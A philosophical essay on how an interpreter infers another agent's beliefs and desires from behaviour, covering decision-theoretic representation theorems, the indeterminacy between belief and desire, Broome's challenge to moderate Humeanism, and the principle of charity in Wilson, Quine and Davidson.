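# Charity and shared structure in interpreting another agent's desires

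## Reading an agent's desires from what it does

People usually explain an action by what the agent wanted and believed. A man drinks from a glass because he wants water and thinks the glass holds water. But he would also drink from it if he wanted poison and thought it held poison, so the drinking alone doesn't favour either explanation. To choose between them, an interpreter has to assume something about what agents are like. Philosophers have disagreed since the mid-twentieth century about how much the interpreter must assume, and in particular about whether the interpreter must assume that the agent wants much of what the interpreter wants.

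The idea that beliefs and desires explain action together is old. *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* names Hume and Freud among those who would endorse it. The American philosopher Donald Davidson called such a pair a "primary reason". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, someone flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. Her action makes sense only given both the desire and the belief. In 1957 Roderick Chisholm used the same point against philosophers who hoped to define each belief by the behaviour that goes with it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) presents his objection, a person who expects rain will take an umbrella only if she also thinks that umbrellas keep rain off and does not want to get wet. Someone who expects rain but enjoys getting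 wet leaves the umbrella at home. Likewise, no desire goes with a particular behaviour regardless of what the agent believes.

Watching the man for longer doesn't settle the matter, because the interpreter can fit the poison explanation to each new action by changing the beliefs or desires it attributes to him. Suppose he walks past a bottle with a poison label and fills his glass at the tap. The explanation still works if he thinks the bottle is a decoy and the tap is contaminated. If he is alive the next day and drinks again, he must think the poison is slow. If he waters his plants from the same tap, he may want to kill them too. If he hands a glass to his daughter, the interpreter can change either the desire or the belief, supposing that he wants her dead or that he thinks she is immune.

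Asking him is of limited help, because he may say he was thirsty to hide his real purpose. An interpreter who does not yet know his language also cannot take the meaning of his words for granted. Davidson saw the same interdependence here, since one needs to know what a speaker believes to know what his sentences mean, and vice versa. Philosophers call the task of working out beliefs, desires and meanings without prior knowledge of any of them radical interpretation.

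Most people would have dropped the poison explanation by the time the man got to his plants, even though it was consistent with everything he did. The bizarre beliefs and desires it credits him with count against it, but the interpreter judges them bizarre by a standard he already held, which he did not get from the man's behaviour.

### Belief, desire and preference

Here, to believe something is to take it to be the case. This doesn't require reflection or even attention. Most people believe they have heads, even when they aren't thinking about it. Desire is harder to define. The simplest proposal is that an agent desires an outcome if it is disposed to act in ways that bring it about, but this implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. The more common proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) associates with Michael Smith, is that an agent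 desires an outcome if it is disposed to take whatever actions *it believes* are likely to bring the outcome about.

The repair puts belief inside the definition of desire, so an interpreter who accepts it cannot test for a desire without assuming something about beliefs. Dennis Stampe also objected to it with the example of a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make her double fault, and who becomes disposed to serve that way out of nervousness, though she very much wants to avoid a double fault. There are also desires that no action can serve, such as the desire never to have been born.

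Some philosophers therefore hold instead that to desire an outcome is to be disposed to enjoy its *seeming* to have come about. This would not help with the man and his glass. If he smiles as he drinks, it shows that he is pleased by what he thinks he is drinking, but the interpreter still has to work out what he thinks it is.

A *basic desire* is a desire for something for its own sake, and an *instrumental desire* is a desire for something as a means to something else. One desire can be both, as when a father wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would lose sleep otherwise. The man's desire to empty this particular glass is presumably instrumental, and it could serve basic desires as different as the desire to quench his thirst and the desire to die. Two people with the same basic desires will want different means if their beliefs differ, so differences in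 instrumental desires are easy to explain. When philosophers ask whether an agent must want what its interpreter wants, the difficult question is therefore about basic desires.

A *preference* is a comparative attitude, wanting one thing more than another. Preferences help an interpreter judge the strength of desires, since an agent who can satisfy only one of two desires will usually act on the stronger. But readiness to act is not a perfect measure of strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire points out that a person who is cheerful or wide awake may be readier to act for a child's welfare than when she is low or sleepy, though she cares about the child just as much.

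### Putting numbers on the trade-off

Decision theorists replace belief and desire with quantities. A *degree of belief* is a number from 0 to 1 for how confident the agent is that something is true. A *utility* is a number for how strongly the agent desires an outcome. The *expected utility* of an act A is then the sum, over the possible states of the world s₁, s₂ and so on, of the agent's degree of belief in each state times the utility of doing A in that state:

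EU(A) = P(s₁) × U(A, s₁) + P(s₂) × U(A, s₂) + …

In *Decision Theory*, Steele and Stefánsson summarise the orthodox theory that an agent facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the greatest expected desirability. An interpreter works backwards from the agent's choice, looking for degrees of belief and utilities that would have made it the best option available.

Suppose the glass holds either water or poison, and leaving it alone has a utility of 0. Here are three interpretations of the man who drinks. The numbers are invented, and only their relations matter.

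| Interpretation | Degree of belief that it is water | Utility of drinking water | Degree of belief that it is poison | Utility of drinking poison | Expected utility of drinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants water, nearly sure it is water | 0.95 | 10 | 0.05 | −100 | 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 |
| Wants poison, nearly sure it is poison | 0.05 | −100 | 0.95 | 10 | −5 + 9.5 = 4.5 |
| Wants water badly, has no idea which it is, minds poison less | 0.5 | 19 | 0.5 | −10 | 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 |

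Drinking scores 4.5 higher than leaving the glass for all three men, so they all drink. The first two men are the pair from the opening example. The third shows that beliefs and utilities can trade off without such an extreme reversal. Each term in the sum is a degree of belief multiplied by a utility, so if the interpreter lowers the degree of belief and raises the utility in proportion, the product does not change.

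Observing more choices rules out some interpretations. If the interpreter offers the man a prize for guessing correctly what is in the glass, the man in the first row will guess water and the man in the second will guess poison, provided that he wants the prize, which is itself an assumption about his desires. The undecided man in the third row may guess either way, so his guess will not distinguish him from the other two. Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 how an interpreter can learn much more by assuming that the agent's preferences are consistent. Later theorists proved representation theorems, which establish that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility for some degrees of belief and utilities. Even then, some ambiguity can remain. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, point out that in Richard Jeffrey's decision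 theory, which Davidson and the philosopher David Lewis both drew on, perfectly consistent preferences fix only the products of probability and utility, and leave the two factors partly open.

Some differences between interpretations are harmless. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so doubling all of them, or adding 7 to each, changes none of the agent's choices, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how hot it is. But the first two rows of the table differ in more than scale, because one describes a man who dreads poison and the other a man who hopes for it.

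### Finding out what an agent wants, and what makes it true

Discussions of interpretation often confuse the question of how an interpreter can find out what an agent wants with the question of what makes it true that the agent wants it. The difference is easy to see with temperature, since people use a thermometer to find out how hot soup is, but the motion of its molecules makes it hot. It is easier to miss with desires, partly because philosophers often pose the second question by telling a story about an interpreter. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson say that the interpreter's search for knowledge only dramatises a question about what the facts consist in. Lewis gave the same warning about his own work on radical interpretation, writing that he was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?"

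An interpreter who assumes that a stranger would rather drink water than poison will nearly always be right, because nearly everyone would. This is a generalisation about people, and a careful interpreter will sometimes find an exception. It is a different kind of claim to say that nothing could count as having desires at all unless it shared many of the interpreter's. No survey of what people want could establish this, and if it is true, it has no exceptions. Evidence that people mostly want similar things is therefore not by itself evidence that all agents must.

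An agent can also have an attitude that nobody is in a position to detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and takes care never to show it.

*Interpretationism* is the view that having a belief or desire consists in, or is settled by, being correctly interpreted as having it. In *Interpretivism*, his name for the view, Byrne formulates it as the claim that a person believes something if and only if a suitably informed Ideal Interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to her. The interpreter must not start out knowing the person's beliefs and desires, or the claim becomes trivial, but she may know more than outward behaviour. For example, if discovering that somebody is a hollow shell controlled from Mars would count against his having any beliefs, she can know that too. Byrne finds the view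 in Davidson and in Daniel Dennett, who held that believing something is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour is best predicted by an interpretation that includes that belief.

The view has some intuitive appeal. If an alien, Rudolfo, stepped out of a spacecraft, became a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaved in every way like his colleagues, many people would say, without asking what is inside his head, that he believes tax returns are due in April. Others think what is inside matters. Representationalists hold that a belief is a stored representation that plays the right role in the mind. Functionalists hold that beliefs and desires are inner states, and that an inner state counts as a particular desire because of its typical causes and effects.

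Philosophers disagree about whether Lewis was an interpretationist. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson count him as one, while Byrne says he certainly was not. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott agrees with Byrne as far as the usual form of interpretationism is concerned, because Lewis took beliefs and desires to be real inner causes of behaviour and so refused to define them by whatever interpretation best fits one individual's behaviour.

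Somebody who thinks that a desire is a representation in the head can say that one interpretation of the man with the glass is right even if no interpreter could ever identify it. An interpretationist can appeal only to the standards for a correct interpretation, so if two interpretations meet them equally well, there is no fact about which is true. Davidson accepted some of this indeterminacy and compared it to the choice between temperature scales, though Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that critics doubt it is that superficial. Rejecting interpretationism does not remove the need for assumptions, however. Lewis thought that the causal roles of inner states also leave their content badly underdetermined, so he added assumptions about what people are apt to believe and want.

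### What an interpreter might assume

Four kinds of assumption have had serious defenders, and they are easier to keep apart with the glass in view.

An interpreter might assume *overlapping desires*. In the strong version, the overlap requirement, an interpreter can credit an agent with desires only if many of them are for things the interpreter also wants or values. An interpreter who likes water and fears poison will then lean towards the water explanation. Since the requirement is for many shared desires, not all, the man could still be odd on this one point, so long as he is not odd on most. The assumption also makes the interpretation depend on the interpreter's own desires. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, following Eriksson and Hájek, observe that if three people with different beliefs, evidence and basic desires each interpreted the same agent charitably, they would reach three different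 interpretations.

The interpreter might instead assume only *a similarly organised mind*. The man may desire different things than she does, but his desires arise, compete and lead to action in the way hers do. For example, thirst follows exertion, and a wish to die usually follows illness, loss or despair. On this assumption the poison explanation is still possible, and the interpreter looks in the man's life for the kind of thing that would produce such a wish in a mind like hers.

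Another candidate is *responsiveness to reasons*, where the interpreter supposes that the man believes roughly what his evidence supports and wants roughly what he has reason to want. If the water came from an ordinary tap, he has evidence that it is water, and the poison explanation implies that he ignores that evidence. Whether he has reason to want poison depends on his circumstances and on what reasons there are, and interpreters may disagree about the latter.

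The principle of charity combines several of these ideas, though its defenders differ in how they combine them. Under this principle, an interpreter should, other things equal, interpret the agent as largely right and largely consistent by the interpreter's own standards.

The least demanding candidate is *consistency*. The interpreter assumes that the man's attitudes fit together: he does not prefer water to wine, wine to poison, and also poison to water, and he takes what he believes to be the means to his ends. This assumption places no limit on what his ends are, so every man in the table passes the test, including the one who hopes the glass is poisoned. Steele and Stefánsson describe decision theory as a minimal account of rationality because it likewise leaves aside which desires are appropriate.

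## 1926 to the 1990s: what choices reveal if only consistency is assumed

An interpreter who offers the man with the glass a prize for guessing its contents has to assume that he wants the prize. Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, describes a way to avoid this assumption. The interpreter first works out from the agent's preferences what would be a prize for her and how good a prize it would be, and then uses the prizes to measure her beliefs.

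### Ramsey's method

Suppose an agent, Vera, has tastes that few readers will share. Of the things an interpreter can offer her, she would most like a bucket of rust, then a box of ash, a bag of gravel, a week by the sea and, last, £10,000. She has no use for the rust and just wants to have it. The interpreter knows this order, but not how strongly she wants each thing or how likely she thinks anything is. He can offer her the things outright or offer gambles, such as rust if it rains tomorrow and money if it doesn't. She understands the offers and believes them.

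He begins by looking for a proposition that Vera doesn't care about in itself and considers exactly as likely as not. Ramsey called a proposition *ethically neutral* if the agent doesn't care whether it is true, other things being equal (morality doesn't come into it). A coin toss will probably do. The interpreter checks that Vera is indifferent between rust with the coin heads up and rust with the coin tails up, and likewise for the other prizes. Then he offers her a choice between two gambles:

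- rust if heads, money if tails
- money if heads, rust if tails

Vera prefers rust to money, so if she thought heads likelier than tails, she would prefer the gamble that pays rust on heads to the one that pays rust on tails. If she is indifferent between them, her degree of belief in heads is 0.5. The interpreter can reach this conclusion without knowing her utilities, so it can come first. But he does need the coin to be neutral. If Vera enjoyed rust more after heads, she might be indifferent between the gambles while thinking heads less likely.

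Next he uses the coin to scale her utilities. He can pick any two numbers for the ends of the scale, such as 0 for money and 100 for rust. A coin gamble between them is worth 50, and if Vera finds gravel exactly as good as that gamble, gravel is worth 50 too. If the sea is as good as a coin gamble between gravel and money, it is worth 25. Ash turns out to be worth 75, halfway between gravel and rust. Ramsey's own definition uses differences in utility. The gap between rust and ash equals the gap between gravel and the sea if Vera is indifferent between "rust if heads, sea if tails" and "ash if heads, gravel if tails". She should be indifferent here, because both gambles are worth 62.5.

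With the prizes scaled, the interpreter can measure her confidence in things other than the coin. Suppose she doesn't care about the weather, and finds "rust if it rains, money if it doesn't" exactly as good as the week by the sea. If b is her degree of belief in rain, then b × 100 + (1 − b) × 0 = 25, so b is 0.25. In general, if an agent is indifferent between getting C for certain and getting A if q is true and B if it is false, then

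degree of belief in q = (U(C) − U(B)) / (U(A) − U(B)).

The answer has to be the same whichever prizes the interpreter uses. If he offers Vera a gamble that gives her rust in rain and gravel otherwise, it should be worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 50 = 62.5 to her, the same as a coin gamble between rust and the sea. If she clearly prefers one of these gambles to the other, her preferences are inconsistent, and no degree of belief in rain will explain them.

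The method separates the three men who drank from the glass, because they would bet differently on what is in a glass that nobody is going to drink. Suppose an interpreter scales each man's prizes from 0 to 100 and offers a bet that gives the best prize if the glass holds water and the worst if it holds poison. The bet is worth 95 to the man who is nearly sure it's water, 5 to the man who is nearly sure it's poison, and 50 to the man who has no idea. The interpreter doesn't have to assume that any of them likes water, just as he didn't have to see anything good in rust. He assumed that Vera's preferences were consistent, that she weighed prizes by how likely she thought they were, and that she understood his offers as he meant them.

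Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls Ramsey's theorem somewhat incomplete and proves a new one that needs no ethically neutral propositions. The best-known complete theorem is Leonard Savage's, from 1954. Savage treated an act as a function from states of the world to consequences, and he required the agent to have preferences over every such function. These include "constant acts", which have the same consequence whatever the state of the world. Constant acts may not exist, since it is hard to think of one that has the same consequence whether or not a meteorite kills everybody. But Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, argues that how serious this problem is depends on how finely the agent distinguishes consequences. If she cares about only two or three differences between ways the world could go, then for each consequence there may well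 be an act that guarantees it.

### Jeffrey's desirability

Offering a gamble can also change the beliefs the interpreter is trying to measure. To find out by Ramsey's method how much Vera would mind a war, he would have to offer her a gamble in which a war happens if a coin lands heads. If she believed he could arrange this, she would have to change many of her other beliefs, and he would be measuring her beliefs after that change.

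In 1965 Richard Jeffrey published a decision theory without gambles. The agent ranks propositions, and one can think of the ranking as how much she would welcome each as news. How good the news is depends on what she thinks would be the case if it were true. Jeffrey called this quantity *desirability*. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the possible worlds in which A is true, then

Des(A) = P(w₁ | A) × U(w₁) + P(w₂ | A) × U(w₂) + …

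where P(w | A) is the agent's degree of belief in w given that A is true. It follows that if A and B cannot both be true,

Des(A or B) = (P(A) × Des(A) + P(B) × Des(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

The news that one of two things has happened is never better than the better of them or worse than the worse of them. Its desirability lies closer to that of whichever the agent thinks more likely, so her ranking reflects her beliefs. Suppose Vera expects one parcel tomorrow at most. Rust from her cousin and rust from her neighbour would please her equally, at a desirability of 15, and no parcel has a desirability of 0. Her degree of belief is 0.15 for rust from the cousin, 0.05 for rust from the neighbour and 0.3 for no parcel. Then "rust from my cousin or no parcel" has a desirability of 2.25 / 0.45 = 5, while "rust from my neighbour or no parcel" has a desirability of 0.75 / 0.35, or about 2.1. An interpreter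 who knew only how she ranked these pieces of news could conclude, without offering her anything, that she thinks the cousin the more likely sender.

In 1966 Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory. The agent's ranking must be complete and transitive. If A and B are incompatible and she prefers one to the other, "A or B" must rank between them. Comparisons like the one with the parcels must come out the same whatever the interpreter uses in place of "no parcel". The ranking must also meet a continuity condition, and it must cover a stock of propositions that can each be divided into more specific ones without end. If her ranking meets these conditions, some assignment of degrees of belief and desirabilities fits all of it. Davidson took up Jeffrey's theory partly because Ramsey's interpreter must describe gambles to the agent in words she already understands.

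### Which differences the preferences cannot settle

Ramsey's theory and Savage's both give unique degrees of belief, and utilities that are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The interpreter can replace the utility function U with a × U + b, for any positive a and any b, because this leaves the order of the options' expected utilities unchanged, as Williams notes in *Affect, desire and interpretation*.

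Other changes that preserve the order of the prizes do not, in general, preserve the order of the gambles. If the interpreter squares Vera's utilities, rust is worth 10,000, gravel 2,500 and money still 0. A coin gamble between rust and money is then worth 5,000, twice as much as gravel, though Vera finds the gamble and gravel equally good. The interpreter can't fix this by assigning her a different degree of belief in heads, because her indifference between the first two gambles already set it at 0.5.

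The Bolker-Jeffrey theorem leaves more open. Let the desirability of a tautology be 0, since it is no news to anybody. If P and Des fit an agent's preferences, then the other assignments that fit them are exactly the ones given by

P\*(A) = P(A) × (1 + c × Des(A))

Des\*(A) = a × Des(A) / (1 + c × Des(A))

where a is positive and c is any number that keeps 1 + c × Des(A) above zero for every A to which she gives some credence. Mathematicians call the change in desirability a fractional linear transformation. When c is 0, this is just a change of unit. Otherwise the interpreter changes the degrees of belief as well as the desirabilities, and the two changes compensate for each other, since P\*(A) × Des\*(A) is always a × P(A) × Des(A).

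Here are two interpretations of Vera as she waits for the post. The second comes from the first by setting a to 1 and c to 1/15.

| What comes tomorrow | Degree of belief, first interpretation | Desirability, first interpretation | Degree of belief, second interpretation | Desirability, second interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 0.2 | 15 | 0.4 | 7.5 |
| No parcel | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
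| Money | 0.5 | −6 | 0.3 | −10 |

Both interpretations rank rust first, then "rust or no parcel", then "no parcel", then "no parcel or money", then money, so Vera's preferences fit both equally well. On one interpretation, she thinks rust is less likely than no parcel, and would be more pleased to get rust than upset to get money. On the other, she thinks rust is more likely than no parcel, and would be more upset to get money than pleased to get rust.

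Her degree of belief in "no parcel", which she neither hopes for nor dreads, is 0.3 in both cases. The order in which she wants things also stays the same, since it was the interpreter's evidence, so she doesn't want the money more than the rust on any permitted interpretation. But the interpretations differ on how strongly she wants each thing and, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson emphasise, on which of two propositions she thinks more likely, if she is not neutral about them. In their example, an agent considers the propositions that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. She surely thinks one of these more likely than the other, but her preferences need not show which.

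The indeterminacy depends on her desirabilities having limits. In the table, c can be anything between −1/15 and 1/6, because beyond those values some degree of belief would be zero or negative. The lower limit on c moves closer to zero as the best news gets better, and the upper limit does so as the worst news gets worse. If desirabilities rise without a ceiling and fall without a floor, c has to be 0, and her degrees of belief are unique. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe the condition as being that, for each proposition, the agent prefers some other proposition. That isn't quite enough, because desirabilities of 9, 9.9, 9.99 and so on keep rising but never pass 10. They doubt that people have unbounded preferences, and it would be odd if an agent needed them to have beliefs at all. Unbounded utilities also lead to the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble whose prizes double in utility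 as their probabilities halve has infinite expected utility. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson make the indeterminacy one part of a trilemma for interpretationists.

### From choices to preferences

These theorems start from preferences, not choices. Elliott argues that an agent's preferences cannot, in general, be derived from what the agent would choose from each pair of options.

Suppose Typikarl, his invented typical agent, has a hundred options and takes the one he likes best. An interpreter cannot tell from this choice how he ranks the eighty-third option against the eighty-fourth, and would like to know which he would choose if those two were all he had. But to choose on that basis, Typikarl would have to know that the other ninety-eight had become impossible, and learning this would force him to rethink a good deal about how the world works. His choice would then show what he prefers given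 those new beliefs, which might not be what he prefers now.

Elliott concedes that the problem is minor when somebody takes away only a few options. An interpreter who offers Vera a choice between gravel and the sea can probably infer from her answer which she prefers. But an interpreter who wants her whole ranking must consider circumstances far from her own, and he can't say what she would believe in them unless he already knows a lot about her beliefs. Elliott concludes that the theorems are useful for understanding how beliefs, values and preferences relate, but that they probably don't show how to get any of these from choices alone.

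### Being describable as a maximiser

Even if the interpreter had Vera's full ranking and found degrees of belief and utilities that fit it, those might not be hers. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) observe in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that someone could represent a cash machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it is a machine.

Their main example is Sherlock Holmes, who starts out as an expected-utility maximiser. A blow to the head gives him all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences, meaning his dispositions to act, unchanged. Holmes is now confident that a certain course of action would put Irene Adler in danger, and he very much wants her to be in danger, but he is disposed to do what keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem still assigns him the beliefs and desires he had before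 the blow, which he no longer has in the story.

Meacham and Weisberg also point out that the theorems establish a unique measure of belief only among measures that obey the laws of probability. One could replace each degree of belief p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns 0.25 into about −0.67, 0.5 into 0 and 0.9 into 8. The new numbers keep propositions in the same order, and an agent who had them could have exactly Vera's preferences if she combined belief and desire by some rule other than expected utility. Lyle Zynda responds that all such measures describe the same state of mind, and that only what they have in common is real. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this gives up too much, because we could then say that Vera thinks snow less likely than rain, but not that she thinks it *much* less likely. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that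 the theorems do not show that the constructed probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief. He would rather start with degrees of belief that aim at the truth, and derive norms for preference from them.

Interpretationists can answer that an interpreter who finds the representation cannot have got the wrong one, because having certain beliefs and desires, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson put the view, just is being representable in this way. They will say that the story about Holmes isn't possible as told, because a man who reliably acts to protect Adler wants her safe, and nothing could make it true that he has Moriarty's desires instead. I don't find a decisive response to this in the Holmes case, since one must already reject interpretationism to be sure that the story makes sense.

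The answer works less well for ordinary people, who often violate the conditions of the theorems. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, though they would save $10 either way. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people reliably violate one of Savage's axioms, and other psychologists found violations of transitivity. Meacham and Weisberg pose a dilemma. If the claim that people have the beliefs and desires in the representation is empirical, the evidence is against it. If it is true by definition, most people have no degrees of belief or utilities in the defined sense, because their preferences have no such representation. An interpretationist could reply that people have whatever beliefs and desires come closest to fitting their preferences. But Meacham and Weisberg say that rival theories,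 such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, predict people's preferences better, so it isn't clear why the closest fit to expected utility should be the right one.

Someone could also deny that the shopper is inconsistent. Perhaps she loves a bargain, and saving $10 on groceries is a better bargain than saving $10 on a computer. Meacham and Weisberg admit that such explanations are possible, but object that utility then becomes whatever is left of preference once belief has been taken out.

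### Maurice's holidays

If an interpreter can always tell such a story, then no agent is ever inconsistent, and it's unclear what the interpreter assumes by assuming consistency. John Broome developed this worry in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). A Humean, in Broome's sense, thinks that no preference is irrational in itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Extreme Humeans think the same of patterns of preference, while moderate Humeans think some patterns are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Most people who hope to interpret an agent by assuming only consistency are moderate Humeans.

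Broome's example is Maurice, who can spend a holiday in Rome, in the mountains or at home. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him, and home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But when the choice is between home and mountaineering, he prefers mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. His preferences therefore form a cycle.

Maurice can reply that he has four outcomes in mind, not three. Staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is one thing, and staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is another, since only the latter is cowardly. His ranking is then:

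1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down mountaineering

The cycle has gone, and Maurice would make exactly the same choices as before.

This seems fair enough in Maurice's case, but anybody can do the same. The man who prefers water to wine, wine to poison and poison to water can say that water is a different outcome when poison was the alternative. If an agent can include in each outcome what he turned down to get it, no set of choices between pairs of options will form a cycle. Transitivity still implies that Maurice prefers staying at home having turned down Rome to staying at home having turned down mountaineering. But nobody can offer him a choice between those two, because each depends on a different alternative having been available. Broome calls such preferences *nonpractical*, and if transitivity constrains only these, it doesn't constrain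 what anybody chooses.

Ramsey's interpreter would also be in trouble, because he worked out Vera's confidence in rain from prizes he had already scaled with the coin. If rust won on a rainy day is a different prize from rust won on heads, its utility is unknown, and he can't calculate her confidence. Savage's theorem also becomes harder to apply, because constant acts, by Elliott's rule of thumb, become less plausible as consequences become more fine-grained. For example, no act could guarantee "home, having turned down mountaineering" in a state of the world where nobody offered Maurice mountaineering.

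Consistency can rule out choices only if there is a limit on which outcomes count as different. Broome proposed that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A rational agent must then be indifferent between outcomes if nothing that distinguishes them could justify a preference. But this makes some preferences irrational in themselves, which Humeans deny is possible. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean position is unstable. A moderate Humean must either accept some rational requirements on what to prefer, and so stop being a Humean, or accept that consistency rules out no possible choice, and so become an extreme Humean.

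### What the limit has to be

One Humean reply to Broome is that decision theory was never meant to determine how an agent's options should be described. According to *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, the standard theory assumes that the description of a decision problem already includes everything relevant to the agent. On this view, Maurice's critic and defender disagree about how to describe his situation, and transitivity applies once they have settled that. This seems right about the theory, but it doesn't help an interpreter, who has to choose a description before knowing what is relevant to the agent.

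James Dreier's reply, from the 1990s, is more useful here. He holds, roughly, that a Humean can distinguish outcomes by what the agent herself cares about, and that whether she cares about a given difference is a question of interpretation, which nobody has to settle by deciding whether the difference is worth caring about. If Maurice minds being a coward, he will probably show it elsewhere too. He might be reluctant to climb back down from a high diving board, or blush when a friend mentions the mountains. If he shows no sign of caring about cowardice except when somebody points out the cycle in his preferences, the interpreter has grounds for saying that he has made up the extra outcome and that his preferences are inconsistent.

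Broome could respond that an interpreter can always find *some* difference that fits. Perhaps Maurice doesn't care about cowardice, but objects to being at home when he has turned down a trip that begins with the letter M. The interpreter can test that by offering him Madrid. If Maurice stays at home, the interpreter can try more and more complicated features without ever running out. The interpreter can also explain away the missing blush by giving Maurice an unusual attitude to friends. Dreier's reply therefore also has to assume that agents mostly care about fairly simple features that come up in many situations, and that caring about something tends to affect more than one choice.

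That assumption goes beyond consistency, but it concerns how desires are organised, not what is desired. Vera meets it easily, because rust is a simple feature and her liking for it shows in every gamble she accepts. The interpreter relies on his own sense of which features are simple, so he might misread an agent who classified things very differently. He could make the same mistake about an agent who shared his values but put them in unfamiliar terms.

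Even Broome's limit requires agreement only about which differences can justify a preference, and two people can agree about that while disagreeing about which side is better. An interpreter who counts cowardice as a real difference between Maurice's two ways of staying at home doesn't have to suppose that Maurice dislikes being cowardly. A man who relished being a coward could rank staying at home after turning down mountaineering above every other option, and his preferences would be just as consistent.

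## 1959 to 1986: charity about beliefs and the principle of humanity

Ramsey's interpreter relied on Vera to understand his offers, and an interpreter who shares no language with her can't. Philosophers first proposed the principle of charity to deal with problems about words, and its early versions concern what speakers refer to and believe.

### Charles and "Caesar"

Neil Wilson gave the principle its name in "Substances without Substrata" (1959), a paper about whether a thing is anything over and above its properties. Along the way he asked how a name comes to stand for one thing and not another. Suppose a man called Charles makes just five assertions with the name "Caesar":

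- Caesar conquered Gaul.
- Caesar crossed the Rubicon.
- Caesar was murdered on the Ides of March.
- Caesar was addicted to the ablative absolute (a construction in Latin grammar).
- Caesar was married to Boudica.

We understand the rest of Charles's vocabulary but know no Roman history. To find out whom he means, Wilson has us examine every individual in the universe and count how many of the five sentences would be true of each. Four would be true of Julius Caesar, and one of Boudica's husband, who lived about a century later. Wilson's Principle of Charity is to choose "that individual which will make the largest possible number of Charles' statements true". By this principle, Charles means Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

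Wilson's rule depends on how many of Charles's beliefs are true, however he came by them. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, points out that Charles might have memorised eight sentences about Caesar as a boy, half of them false, and been lucky enough to forget most of the false ones. Bad luck is a bigger problem for the rule. Suppose a teacher told Charles about Caesar but muddled her notes and credited Caesar with four things that Pompey did. By Wilson's rule, Charles is mostly right about Pompey but has the wrong name for him, though it seems more natural to say that he is mostly wrong about Caesar.

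### Quine's linguist

Wilson's interpreter has the advantage of already understanding "Gaul" and "Boudica". W. V. Quine removed this advantage in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any she knows, with nobody to interpret for her. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "Gavagai!" She can try the word on other occasions and note whether people assent or dissent. She has to use this kind of evidence to write a manual for translating everything they say.

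She can translate logical words early. If adding a word to a short sentence always turns assent into dissent, she translates the word as "not". If a word joins two sentences, and people assent to the whole exactly when they assent to both parts, she translates it as "and". Suppose a traveller tells her that these people believe flat contradictions, of the form "p and not p". (The anthropologist Lucien Lévy-Bruhl had written about "prelogical" peoples, and Quine was attacking a caricature of his view.) By the test for "and", anyone who assents to "p and not p" must assent to both p and "not p". By the test for "not", anyone who assents to "not p" dissents from p. Nobody can both assent to p and dissent from it, so the traveller must have mistranslated something.

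Quine's general maxim was that "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". If people standing in the rain won't assent to a sentence, the linguist has reason not to translate it as "It is raining". Quine compared the maxim to Wilson's principle, but Wilson chooses the interpretation that makes the most statements true. Quine's linguist rejects particular translations that would have people say something obviously false, and she can leave them with any number of less obvious errors.

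Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, thinks Quine meant falsehoods that are obvious to the linguist's own community, and reports Christopher Cherniak's objection that what startles the linguist need not startle the people she is translating. Readers of Quine also disagree about what kind of rule charity is. Hans-Johann Glock takes it as a guide to what people are likely to believe, which would allow exceptions. Gibson takes it as a condition that any acceptable translation has to meet, though he admits that Quine's talk of likelihood suggests otherwise.

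On both readings, the maxim covers only beliefs, so a linguist could follow it perfectly and still conclude that everyone in the village collects rust for its own sake.

### Kurt and the weather

Donald Davidson asked in 1973 how an interpreter could understand Kurt, who says "Es regnet". She can often tell that Kurt holds a sentence true before she knows what it means, because people mostly assert what they take to be true. But meaning and belief can trade off, as belief and desire did for the man with the glass. If Kurt says "Es regnet" whenever it rains, perhaps the sentence means that it is raining, and he has noticed. But it could also mean that the sun is shining, if he mistakenly thinks the sun is shining whenever it rains.

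Davidson's solution was to hold belief steady. The interpreter assumes that Kurt is right about most things, especially plain matters like the weather, and works out what his sentences mean from the circumstances in which he holds them true. Once she has worked out what some sentences mean, she can also find mistakes. In a case that Siantonas describes, someone standing well back from a window running with condensation says "Es regnet", and Kurt, who is right beside the window, challenges him. The interpreter can now tell that the first speaker is wrong about the weather because he mistook the condensation for rain.

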